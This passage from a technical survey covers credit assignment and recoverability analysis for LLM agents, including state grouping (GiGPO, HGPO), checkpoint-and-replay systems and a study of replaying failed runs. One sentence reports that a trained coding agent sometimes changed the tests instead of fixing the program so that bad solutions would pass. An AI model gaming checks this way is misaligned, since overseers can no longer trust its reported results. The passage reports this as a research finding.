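State keys are also useful for training agents, where the difficulty is working out which actions deserve credit for a success. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, runs an agent several times on the same task and compares the results, but it gives every step of a run the same credit. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison between steps. Its method, GiGPO, starts eight runs from the same point and builds a lookup table that lists, for each state, every action that any of the runs took there.

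Each action is then scored by the reward that followed it, discounted for delay. The action's advantage is this score minus the average for the group. (One version also divides by the group's standard deviation.)

In an example from Feng and colleagues, two runs reach the same page of search results in a web shop. The first run clicks the second item, which is wrong, then goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. The second run moves to the next page of results and eventually fails. The paper's settings are a reward of 10 for success and a discount factor of 0.95. If each of these actions takes one step, the group looks like this:

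| Action on the results page | Steps until the purchase | Discounted reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the first item | 1 | 9.50 | +3.48 |
| Click the second item | 3 | 8.57 | +2.55 |
| Go to the next page | No purchase | 0 | −6.02 |

The wrong click scores almost as well as the right one because the agent recovered from it. The scores therefore partly reflect recovery, but only through what this agent went on to do. The lowest score comes from a single failed run, and the agent may well have been able to get back from the next page.

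Repeated states were common in ALFWorld, the simulated household. At every point in training that the researchers examined, fewer than 35% of the groups had only one member. Early in training, many repeats came from invalid actions and loops, and more than a fifth of the groups had at least ten members. Late in training, most groups had six to eight members, because all eight runs were doing much the same thing. This makes dead ends harder to analyze, since a competent agent rarely visits the states where something has gone wrong.

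GiGPO treats what the agent observes as the state. One ALFWorld observation is "Nothing happens", and matching on that text alone would match moments in different rooms. Feng and colleagues mention the opposite risk, that noise or small differences could prevent matches in more complex environments. If no states match, GiGPO gives the same credit as GRPO, so training can continue, but an analyst would have only one outcome for each state and could conclude very little.

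### Matched states with different histories

Two runs can be in the same state but have different contexts, and the context affects how an agent behaves. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) show that these differences in context bias comparisons of actions. They compared GiGPO's estimates with estimates from steps that shared both the current state and the history in the prompt, and found clear differences.

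Suppose that after either of two actions, X or Y, agents succeed 60% of the time if their context is clean and 40% of the time if it contains errors. Half of the runs have a clean context, and agents choose X in 80% of those. They choose X in only 20% of the runs with errors. The pooled success rate is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% after X and 44% after Y. Pooling makes X look 12 percentage points better, although the choice between X and Y makes no difference.

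HGPO, a method from He and colleagues, puts each step into several comparison groups. Group 0 contains all steps with the same current state. Group 1 contains only those that also had the same previous state, group 2 those that had the same previous two, and so on up to group K, where K is the number of past steps in the agent's prompt. Stricter groups have less bias, but fewer steps in them have another step to be compared with. The figures below are for K = 4.

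| Earlier states that must also match | Steps with a match, ALFWorld | Steps with a match, WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 90% |
| 1 | 77% | 59% |
| 2 | 54% | 40% |
| 3 | 34% | 21% |
| 4 | 19% | 9% |

HGPO combines the advantages from all the groups. Group k gets the weight

wₖ = (k + 1)^α / Σ (j + 1)^α,

where the sum runs over all groups j from 0 to K. With K = 4 and α = 1, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so the strictest group counts five times as much as the loosest. With α = 0 all groups count equally, and with α = 2 the strictest group gets 45% of the weight. On ALFWorld, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in 92.1% of tasks with α = 0, 94.9% with α = 1 and 93.6% with α = 2. Training on only the steps with fully matching histories failed.

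The benefit over GiGPO was modest. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and K = 4, the success rate rose from 93.3% to 94.9% on ALFWorld and from 73.2% to 78.1% on WebShop, a simulated shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points. He et al. suggest that the larger model takes fewer unnecessary steps, which leaves less bias to correct.

Averaging over groups is a sensible compromise for training, but it would hide dead ends. Suppose an analyst used the same weights to estimate success rates. The strictest group contains only runs without a backup, so its success rate is 0. The four looser groups mix runs with and without a backup and have a success rate of 45%. The weighted average is 10/15 × 45% = 30%, which replaces the correct estimate of 0, as smoothing does.

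Even HGPO's strictest groups can match moments whose underlying states differ. HGPO compares the last few states but not the actions between them, so deleting a backup and renaming a folder look the same if both commands print nothing. The comparison also doesn't go back far enough to include damage from thirty steps earlier.

### Keys that the agent writes

When users write freely to an agent, exact matches almost never occur, so Bao and colleagues have the agent write a description of the situation before each action. The description lists what the task needs, what information is still missing, and the latest tool calls with their results. A fixed rule, designed separately for each kind of task, then reduces the description to a key.

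For bookings, the key contains the type of booking, the pending action, which details the agent knows and the result of the last tool call. For example, it records whether the agent knows the party size, but not the number itself. Steps form a group if they belong to the same task, have the same key and come from at least three runs. During training, the share of steps in such groups rose from 30% to 48%.

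Bao and colleagues write that the description "need not be correct to be useful". Their agent listed as missing about half of the details it had received, and in earlier experiments, rewarding accurate descriptions did not improve its performance. If an agent makes the same mistake whenever it is in the same situation, the key still groups the right steps together. The grouping also mattered more than writing the descriptions. On ToolWOZ, with about 40% of the customer's sentences missing, an agent trained with the groups succeeded in 76.8% of tasks, compared with 60.1% for an agent that wrote the same descriptions but was trained without the groups.

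Consistency is not enough for detecting dead ends. An agent that always writes "a backup exists" without checking is consistent, but it produces the same key in A and B. Leaving out the values causes a similar problem. If the agent books a non-refundable table for two in one run and correctly books one for eight in another, the two runs can share a key even though only the first contains a costly mistake.

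For retail tasks, the key includes the order in focus, the last result and whether the request is done. It has no field for a different order that the agent cancelled by mistake ten turns ago. If the shop can't restore cancelled orders, the run could be at a dead end that the key doesn't show.

### Joining runs at matched states

GiGPO scores each action by how its own run ended. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead joins the runs wherever their states match. It uses the counts of actions and transitions to build a small model with two endpoints, success and failure. It then solves one set of linear equations to find each state's discounted chance of success if the agent keeps behaving as it did in these runs.

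A state from which every recorded run failed can now get a positive value if one of those runs later passed through a state from which another run succeeded. An analyst could use such cases to find failed runs that were still recoverable.

But a false merge can join runs that don't belong together. If the key is the listing without the time, run 3 could delete the backup in the joined model and then restore the file as run 1 did.

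Ren and colleagues don't smooth their counts, so untried routes can look like dead ends, as in TriCEGAR. Slow runs can also make a route look like a dead end, because runs that exceed the time limit count as failures. Ren and colleagues say that their analysis concerns the recorded process rather than the environment's real dynamics.

They also criticize an earlier method that values each state by its shortest observed route to success, because a single rare route can dominate the estimate. The objection is fair for training, where typical results matter. But the shortest-route method is closer to what the analyst needs for identifying dead ends, since one real route to success is enough to show that a state isn't one.

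### Screens that look alike

With ordinary apps and websites, an outside analyst usually sees only the screen. *ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) builds reusable maps of websites in which each state is a page template, defined by the kinds of elements it contains. Two forums with different posts therefore count as the same state, as do two pages that differ only in the number of items in a list, even if one list is empty.

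This suits the purpose, because it keeps the map small and the agent can read the current items when it needs them. With these maps, agents succeeded in 91% of 655 tasks. But a page that lists three backups would have the same key as the same page with none, so the key omits the difference between A and B even though it is visible on the screen.

*GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares keys based on appearance with keys based on function. GUITAR, a tool for finding where agents fail in apps and on websites, treats two screens as the same state if they allow the same useful action towards the same goal, even if they look different. The main alternative was image hashing, which gives similar-looking pictures similar codes.

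The researchers judged the groupings by action consistency. They measured how similarly actions were worded within the same transition, then subtracted the similarity across different transitions. A larger difference means the states separate different kinds of behaviour more cleanly. A third method, PageAgent, used a vision-language model to merge similar pages.

| Method | Average number of states | Action-consistency gap |
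|---|---|---|
| Image hashing | 14 | 9.75 |
| PageAgent | 30 | 10.7 |
| GUITAR | 11 | 24.2 |

GUITAR's advantage did not hold on the car-sales site Carmax, where its gap was 10.2 and image hashing's was 11.4. GUITAR's results for the six individual apps and sites average 23.7, slightly less than the reported 24.2.

GUITAR can merge a screen that has a usable backup with one that doesn't, if trying the same restore button is sensible on both. Abstractions that preserve only the best action can do the same. So a large gap does not show that dead ends remain distinguishable from recoverable states.

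Zhang and colleagues also tested how sensitive their diagnosis is to labeling errors by wrongly merging or splitting 10% of the state labels at random. The ranking of states by number of failures hardly changed, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 on the two datasets. This suggests that the diagnosis can still find the states where agents often fail when some labels are wrong. Dead ends are easier to miss, because a single false merge can hide one. Real merging errors are also not random, and tend to occur where screens look alike but the stored data differ.

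Even a good key would leave little evidence about rarely visited states. In three of the apps and sites, the least visited quarter of states accounted for only 4% of all steps on average.

GraceBench, a benchmark by a different team, has much finer states. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explored ten mobile apps and recorded 3,265 screen observations. They removed unstable text, merged equivalent screens and reviewed the results by hand, which left 2,909 states, or about 1.1 observations per state. Exploration is meant to find new screens, so ordinary runs would probably repeat states more often.

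During exploration, the researchers treated payments, order submissions and changes of authorization as boundaries, which is a sensible precaution on real apps. These actions are among the most likely to be irreversible, so the resulting graphs probably contain little about what happens after them.

GraceBench counts an agent as recovered when it returns from a detour to a valid screen or transition for the task. An agent that deleted something during the detour could meet this condition and still be unable to finish the task. Since 51% of successful runs contained a detour or a loop, leaving the expected path doesn't reliably indicate a dead end.

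### Similar enough to match

Some programs match pages by similarity instead of requiring equal keys. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how testing tools do this when they explore a website. The tool compares a new page's text, structure or appearance with one representative page from each existing state. If any similarity exceeds a threshold, the page joins the state with the most similar representative. Otherwise, it becomes a new state.

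How pages are grouped into states can depend on the order in which they arrive. For example, suppose three pages sit at positions 0, 8 and 16 on a line, and pages less than 10 apart count as similar. If they arrive in that order, the page at 8 joins the page at 0, and the page at 16 starts a new state because it is too far from the representative at 0. If the page at 8 arrives first, the other two join it, and the three pages form one state instead of two.

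A threshold can also match two pages that differ in an important detail. On a page with 5,000 characters, changing "3 backups" to "0 backups" changes only 0.02% of the text, so any threshold loose enough to ignore a clock or an advertisement would probably treat the two pages as the same state.

For testers, a false split wastes time because the tool tests the same function again, and a false merge leaves functions untested. Liu and colleagues combined six abstractions with different testing tools and found that the best abstraction depended on the tool. Strict, detailed states suited tools that systematically search a graph of the website, while compact states suited tools that use reinforcement learning.

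### Keys for finding dead ends

Studying dead ends requires both strict and compact states. Deciding whether any route to the goal exists is a search problem, which favours strict states, but estimating an agent's chances from recorded runs requires repeated visits to the same state, which favours compact ones.

Compact keys fail in the cases that matter most for recoverability. Irreversible damage, such as a deleted volume, a cancelled order or a revoked permission, is often in stored data, and the page can look the same before and after. Strict keys over the stored data would separate these cases but leave very few repeated states. Even if all eight runs of a GiGPO group reached exactly the same state and failed, the 95% upper bound on the agent's chance of success from that state would be 31%.

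Strict keys are more useful for showing that a failed run was recoverable. One success from an exactly matching state is enough, as long as the key covers everything that affects the outcome and both agents had the same permitted actions. Having few matches then limits how many cases the analyst can settle, but doesn't make the answers wrong.

As a compromise, the analyst can hash only the stored items that affect the goal. For the damaged file, these might be the file's contents, every known copy, the agent's permissions and the number of steps left. The hash would leave out logs and timestamps, so runs that took different routes could still match. This applies AutoWebWorld's rule to a real computer, but without its guarantee, because the list, like ProbGuard's predicates, may omit something important. To test a suspected false merge, the analyst can run the same command from both moments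 and compare the results, if both situations still exist or were saved.

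## Can saving and re-running a run replace a model of it?

Every model so far needs a rule for deciding when two situations count as the same state. An analyst who can save a run can avoid needing this rule by saving the situation at one step, letting the agent continue from the saved copy many times, and counting how many continuations succeed.

In the damaged-file example, about 75 of 100 continuations will succeed if a backup exists, and all of them will fail if none does. The analyst doesn't need to know that backups matter, because the saved disk includes the backup if there is one. The fraction of continuations that succeed estimates V(e, c), the agent's chance of success from one environment state and context. This method doesn't involve merging, so it can't produce false merges.

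The method requires the restored copy to behave like the original. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a sandbox forkable for h steps if every fixed sequence of h actions has the same outcome probabilities from the restored copy as from the original. Re-running from a checkpoint that doesn't meet this condition can give a wrong count.

### What a checkpoint restores

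The simplest method saves only the list of actions. To return to step 40, a program resets the environment and repeats the first 39 actions. This works if the same actions always have the same effects. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) train agents to use graphical interfaces. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, they warn that a replay can diverge from the original run if a page loads slowly or an animation is still running. Replay is also slow. In their two test environments, repeating ten steps took 11 to 16 seconds, while restoring a checkpoint took about 3 seconds. Replay can also repeat effects outside the environment, such as sending a customer the same email twice.

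AgentRewind, a program that lets a stuck agent go back to an earlier step, saves the agent's context and the files in its workspace folder. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentRewind* that going back reverses later edits, restores deleted files and removes new ones. The program takes earlier messages and results from a log instead of repeating the actions, so it doesn't send the same email twice. But it doesn't restore anything outside the workspace, such as a package installed elsewhere on the disk. Git may restore even less. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Belayer* that Git is sufficient only when all the relevant state is source code that someone has committed.

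SPROUT (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training coding agents, saves the state of the whole disk and the matching context after every turn. It runs each attempt in its own small virtual machine and saves the disk by storing only the parts that changed during the turn. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider that saving the memory of running programs at every step would use too many resources, so they forbid background processes. Every command has to finish before the turn ends, so everything that persists is on the disk. The checkpoints are therefore complete for the tasks that SPROUT allows, but these exclude tasks in which an agent has to keep a web server or a debugger running between turns.

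Chai and colleagues also save running programs, using CRIU, a Linux tool that writes the memory of running processes to disk. A checkpoint therefore includes the browser's memory as well as its files. Restoring a checkpoint closes any open network connections, so each continuation has to make new ones. They check that the restored system responds and can produce a screenshot, and in further tests they compare observations and task scores before and after restoring. They say these checks do not prove that the original and restored states are fully equivalent.

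Files and memory must also come from the same moment. If a program restores only the files, running processes may still hold in memory file contents that are no longer on the disk, as Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox*. If it restores only the processes, they will work with files that have since changed. DeltaBox restores both together in an average of 1.86 milliseconds, while a method that copied the files and repeated the earlier actions took 14.2 seconds.

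Some systems return to an earlier point in a run but deliberately continue with a different context. AgentRewind adds notes about the failed attempt. Planarian (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the environment but keeps the agent's whole context, so the agent still has the record of what went wrong. This helps with recovery, but an agent's chances depend on its context, so these continuations don't measure its chances from the original situation. To measure those, an analyst would have to restore the old context exactly.

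| Method | Context | Files | Running programs | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating recorded actions | From the record | Exact only if actions always have the same effects | Same condition as for files | Repeats the effects |
| AgentRewind | Restored, with notes added | Workspace only | No | No |
| SPROUT | Restored | Whole disk | Not allowed between turns | No |
| Chai and colleagues | Restored | Whole container | Yes, but without network connections | No |
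| Planarian | Left as it is | Whole container | Yes | Only changes it can reverse |

### What stays changed

Restoring a saved copy of the agent's machine doesn't undo changes made elsewhere. Sent messages are not recalled, and other people's edits to a shared document remain. In the PocketOS incident, restoring a checkpoint of the user's computer from just before the deletion would have brought back the access token but not the database.

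Outside services can also make continuations affect one another. Suppose an agent needs a one-time code to restore a file. The first continuation uses the code and succeeds, and the other 99 fail because the code no longer works. The analyst counts a success rate of 1%, although the first continuation may have been almost certain to succeed and the others had no chance. A delay before re-running can also make the result misleading. If an analyst restores a run three days after it deleted a volume at Railway, the 48-hour limit for reversing the deletion has passed, even though the run was recoverable when the deletion happened.

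Restoring only part of a task can create new contradictions. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that looks up three people's calendars, proposes meeting times and sends invitations, but the calendar data turns out to be out of date. A program can easily roll back the lookup, but the invitations have already gone out, and a new lookup may show that the time they name is unavailable.

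Planarian offers a partial solution for outside services. It sits between the agent and the service and records how to reverse each change. For a database, it saves the old rows before changing them. The prototype supports SQL databases, and Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. If the service can't create separate branches of its data, an analyst would have to run the continuations one after another, because parallel copies of a run can't use it. Planarian also rejects any request that it can't reverse, which makes the agent safer but changes the action set. The rejected requests may include the ones that create dead ends, and perhaps some that would repair damage.

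Another solution is to record an outside service's replies and play them back. Li and colleagues do this for some coding tasks, recording the web requests made while a known solution runs. If an agent makes a request that doesn't match the recording, the system reports an error and the researchers exclude the task. An analyst using this method therefore couldn't observe a recovery that depends on a new request, such as downloading another copy of a lost file.

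Li and colleagues also run each known solution three times and drop the task if the test results differ. This removed 6.8% of the candidate tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. Some unreliable tests will still pass this filter. For example, a test that fails 10% of the time has about a 73% chance of giving the same result in all three runs (0.9³ + 0.1³).

### Variation in the model's output

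Even with a perfect checkpoint, two continuations will usually differ. Some of this variation comes from random sampling at a positive temperature, which is what the analyst wants to measure, but agents' runs also diverge at temperature 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares repeated runs of coding agents and reports that, for one agent, the first difference typically came at token 56 at temperature 0 and at token 5 at temperature 1. A single different token changes the context for everything after it, so the runs can end up following quite different strategies.

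One common cause of differences between re-runs is the way servers group requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server can carry out a model's calculations slightly differently depending on how many other requests it is processing at the same time. This changes the rounding errors, and sometimes which token is most probable. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such variation has a significant effect on token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none on those close to 0 or 1.

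Restoring a saved context may add another difference between runs, because servers often store intermediate results for text they have already processed and may have to recalculate them after a restore. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this effect with one request at a time, so that other requests can't interfere. With the stored results switched off, the output repeated token for token. Reusing them changes how many tokens the model processes at once, which can change the output. The paper also cites a study in which switching the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

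An analyst can still count successes over many continuations, because small rounding differences act as one more source of chance. But comparing new continuations with the original run is risky, since the server load, the software or even the model may have changed in the meantime. It is fairer to compare them with new continuations in which the agent repeats its original action.

### Replaying failures in a simulated back office

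Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, make this comparison to test how well AI models diagnose failed runs. A diagnosing model reads the full record of a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a different action for it. A program restores the situation just before that step and carries out the new action. The original agent then continues on its own.

The agents work in OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online retailer. They read company documents, issue refunds, cancel orders, adjust stock and email customers. OpsWorld is deterministic and keeps its whole state in one data structure, so repeating the recorded actions restores that state exactly. The program that repeats them checks that every observation matches the record byte for byte before it changes anything. Another program then compares the final state with the correct one, checking refunds to the cent.

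For each diagnosis, the program runs five continuations with the new action and five with the agent's original action at the same step. Canale and Soulis call the second set a placebo, and they score the diagnosis by

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

If four of five continuations succeed with the new action and one of five succeeds with the original, the causal repair is 60 percentage points. Without the placebo, the diagnosis would get credit for successes that would have happened anyway. The program also deletes or shortens free text in the new action so that the diagnosing model can't use it to give the agent a plan.

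To select runs with stable outcomes, Canale and Soulis started with 143 candidates: 65 successful runs and 78 failures on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. They restored each run to just before its first irreversible action, had the agent repeat that action, and let it continue five times. They kept a failed run if at most one continuation succeeded, and a successful run if at least four did. This left 103 runs, including 62 failures. The continuations of those 62 runs succeeded 3.5% of the time.

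The selection explains why this figure is so low. It removed the 16 failed runs that were easiest to recover, those where at least two of the five continuations succeeded. It also removed 24 of the 65 successful runs because at least two continuations of each failed. These runs may have succeeded partly by luck, so a success in a trace doesn't show that the agent was likely to succeed.

The 62 failed runs averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with a causal repair of 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). Agents succeeded in 55.8% of continuations that used its new actions and in about 4.5% of those that used the original ones. No difference between the 13 diagnosing models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In five of the failed runs, no model's new action led to a success.

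### A missing email and a wrong refund

One failed run shows how much the choice of action matters. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the right refunds, but at step 43 of 44 it sent an email that didn't meet the requirements. Nine of the 13 models proposed a better email for that step. With seven of these emails, all five continuations succeeded, and with each of the other two, four of five did. Recovery was also possible after the original email. When the agent sent it again, one continuation in five succeeded, presumably because the agent then sent a second, correct email.

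Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42 from €2.66 to €12.26, and all five continuations failed. With the original refund, three of five succeeded, because the agent had another chance to write the email. The causal repair, or change in success rate, was −60 percentage points.

OpsWorld's rules come close to proving that the larger refund created a dead end, which five failures can't do. The recorded run's only fault was the email, so €2.66 was the right amount. The final check requires exact refunds, and no tool can reverse a refund. Unless the refund tool accepts negative amounts, no later action could have made the run pass. Here, an analyst would learn more from the environment's rules than from hundreds of further continuations.

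### Where in a run a single action helps

Canale and Soulis also report how success varied with the position of the chosen step.

| Position of the chosen step | Diagnoses | Success with original action | Success with new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 62 | 19% | 66% |
| Second quarter | 50 | 5% | 40% |
| Third quarter | 206 | 2% | 29% |
| Last quarter, except the final step | 357 | 9% | 48% |
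| Final step | 117 | 0% | 90% |

Each row contains different runs, so the table doesn't show how the chances changed within any one run. The last row contains a zero because repeating the final action ends the run in exactly the same state as before.

The 90% is more informative. In these cases, the agent was about to declare an unfinished task complete, and one different action was usually enough for the run to succeed. Once a goal becomes unreachable, it stays unreachable, so a success when re-running from the final step shows that no earlier action had made the goal unreachable. It doesn't show that the run was still recoverable after the original final action.

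Restoring failed runs to a random step and repeating the agent's own action led to success in 27.7% of continuations, compared with 3.5% when restoring to the first irreversible action. Many of the random steps probably came earlier, when the agent could still read a document it had skipped the first time. Each success proves that the failed run was still recoverable at the restored step.

### What five continuations can show

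Continuations that keep the original action estimate this agent's chance of success from the saved point. Continuations that start with a new action estimate its chance after one step of outside help. Neither estimates P∗, the chance of success under the best possible policy.

The estimates are also rough. By the bound given earlier, if all five of five re-runs fail, the chance of success could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If all five succeed, we can conclude only that the chance is at least 55%, at the same confidence.

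Each of the five runs that no model repaired may have up to 65 failed continuations, because 13 models made diagnoses. The models often chose different steps and actions, so these continuations don't share a single chance of success. If all 65 had started from the same situation with the same action, the upper bound on that chance would be about 4.5%.

These five runs are not proven dead ends either. A single new action can't fix several independent mistakes. When a failed run had at least three kinds of error in its final state, the average causal repair was only 13.4 points, compared with 73.5 when the only errors were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email. Two new actions might have saved some of the five runs, and so might a stronger agent, since the agents in the study were all small models.

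By contrast, one successful continuation does prove that the restored situation was recoverable. It proves the same about the original run only if the checkpoint restored everything that affected the outcome. For example, if an outside service has been repaired since the original run, a continuation could succeed even though the original run could not have.

The check for success must also be reliable. Li and colleagues found that in 6.6% of their trained agent's failures, the agent had changed the tests instead of fixing the program. Changing the tests can make a bad solution pass, so they needed a separate audit to count these cases as failures.

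A run is recoverable if the agent can still succeed by any permitted route, so an analyst testing for recoverability should give the agent as much help as possible. SPROUT gives such help when a coding run fails. The agent's own model reads the failed attempt and the test feedback, chooses an earlier turn to restart from, and writes a new first action. The agent gets up to four continuations in the first round and three in the second.

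Liu and colleagues report that this raised the share of solved tasks on DeepSWE from 72.3% to 98.2% with the model Kimi K3. About 94% of the tasks that Kimi K3 failed at first therefore had a continuation that passed. The same calculation gives about 67% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 75% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Each success shows that the failed run was recoverable at the chosen turn, but not how far beyond that turn it remained recoverable. The percentages also don't measure the agents' chances of recovering unaided, because the models had test feedback that an agent normally wouldn't.

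AgentRewind's results have the same limitation. On 82 engineering tasks, agents that could go back solved more tasks than agents that had to continue from where they were. This shows that going back helps, but not that the abandoned situations were dead ends.

### The cost of testing every step

An analyst needs roughly 300 failures in a row to show that an agent's chance of success from one situation is below about 1%. Doing this at every step of a 66-step run could take 66 × 300 = 19,800 partial runs, while the whole ReplayRCA study used 6,258, including development and pilot tests.

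If each continuation takes as many steps as the original run had left, the continuations average about 33 steps and total about 650,000. ReplayRCA's model calls averaged about 12,000 input tokens each. At that rate, examining one failed run would take about 8 billion input tokens. Restoring the checkpoints would be a minor part of the work. At 3 seconds each, 19,800 restores would take 16.5 hours on one machine, and at DeltaBox's speed they would take less than a minute.

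Counterfactual Rollout Replay trains coding agents by working out which actions deserve credit, and it tests only a few steps in each run. At each chosen step, it restores the sandbox, has the agent take a different action, and lets the agent continue once. The credit for the original action is the original result minus the new one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. For example, the original action gets +1 if the original run passed and the alternative failed.

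To choose the steps, the program calculates

score = H × (1 + 0.6 × type).

H is the average entropy of the tokens in the action. It measures how evenly the model's probability was spread over the alternatives, and is close to zero when one alternative for each token had nearly all the probability. The type is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running a specific test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for editing a file. A file edit with an entropy of 0.5 scores 0.8, and a file read with the same entropy scores 0.5. The program takes up to four steps with the highest scores, but only if their entropy is above 0.4, and it never takes the final submission.

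A single continuation per step gives very little information about any one run, but it can still be useful in training, where chance errors partly cancel out over 24,000 runs. With the same training time on the same hardware, an agent trained with this method solved 41.7% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for an agent trained with ordinary GRPO. In a smaller experiment, the advantage disappeared when saving, restoring and re-running took four times as long.

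This way of choosing steps is poorly suited to finding dead ends, because it skips actions the agent takes confidently. If an agent almost always runs the same cleanup script, and the script deletes the only backup, the entropy is close to zero and the program never tests that step. Chai and colleagues' method has the same problem. They sample eight actions in each situation and keep the situation for training only if the actions differ enough, which rules out a six-to-two split but allows five-to-three.

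An analyst looking for dead ends could instead test the situations just before and after irreversible actions. ReplayRCA's runs average 17 such actions each, including the call that ends the run. The analyst would need a list of the irreversible actions, which is easy to write for OpsWorld's tools but not for a shell.

In a deterministic environment, it also makes sense to start near the end of the run, because one success from a late step shows that the run was still recoverable at every earlier step. If the late continuations all fail, the analyst can try the middle of the run and keep halving the remaining steps. For 66 steps, this takes at most seven tests, or 2,100 continuations at 300 per test.

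But the halving can fail because an agent's chance of success may rise later in a run. Suppose an agent almost never finds a certain archive, but found it at step 40 of the recorded run. All 300 continuations from step 33 might fail, while most of those from step 45 would succeed. An analyst who took the failures at step 33 as proof of a dead end would search the first half of the run for a fatal action that isn't there.
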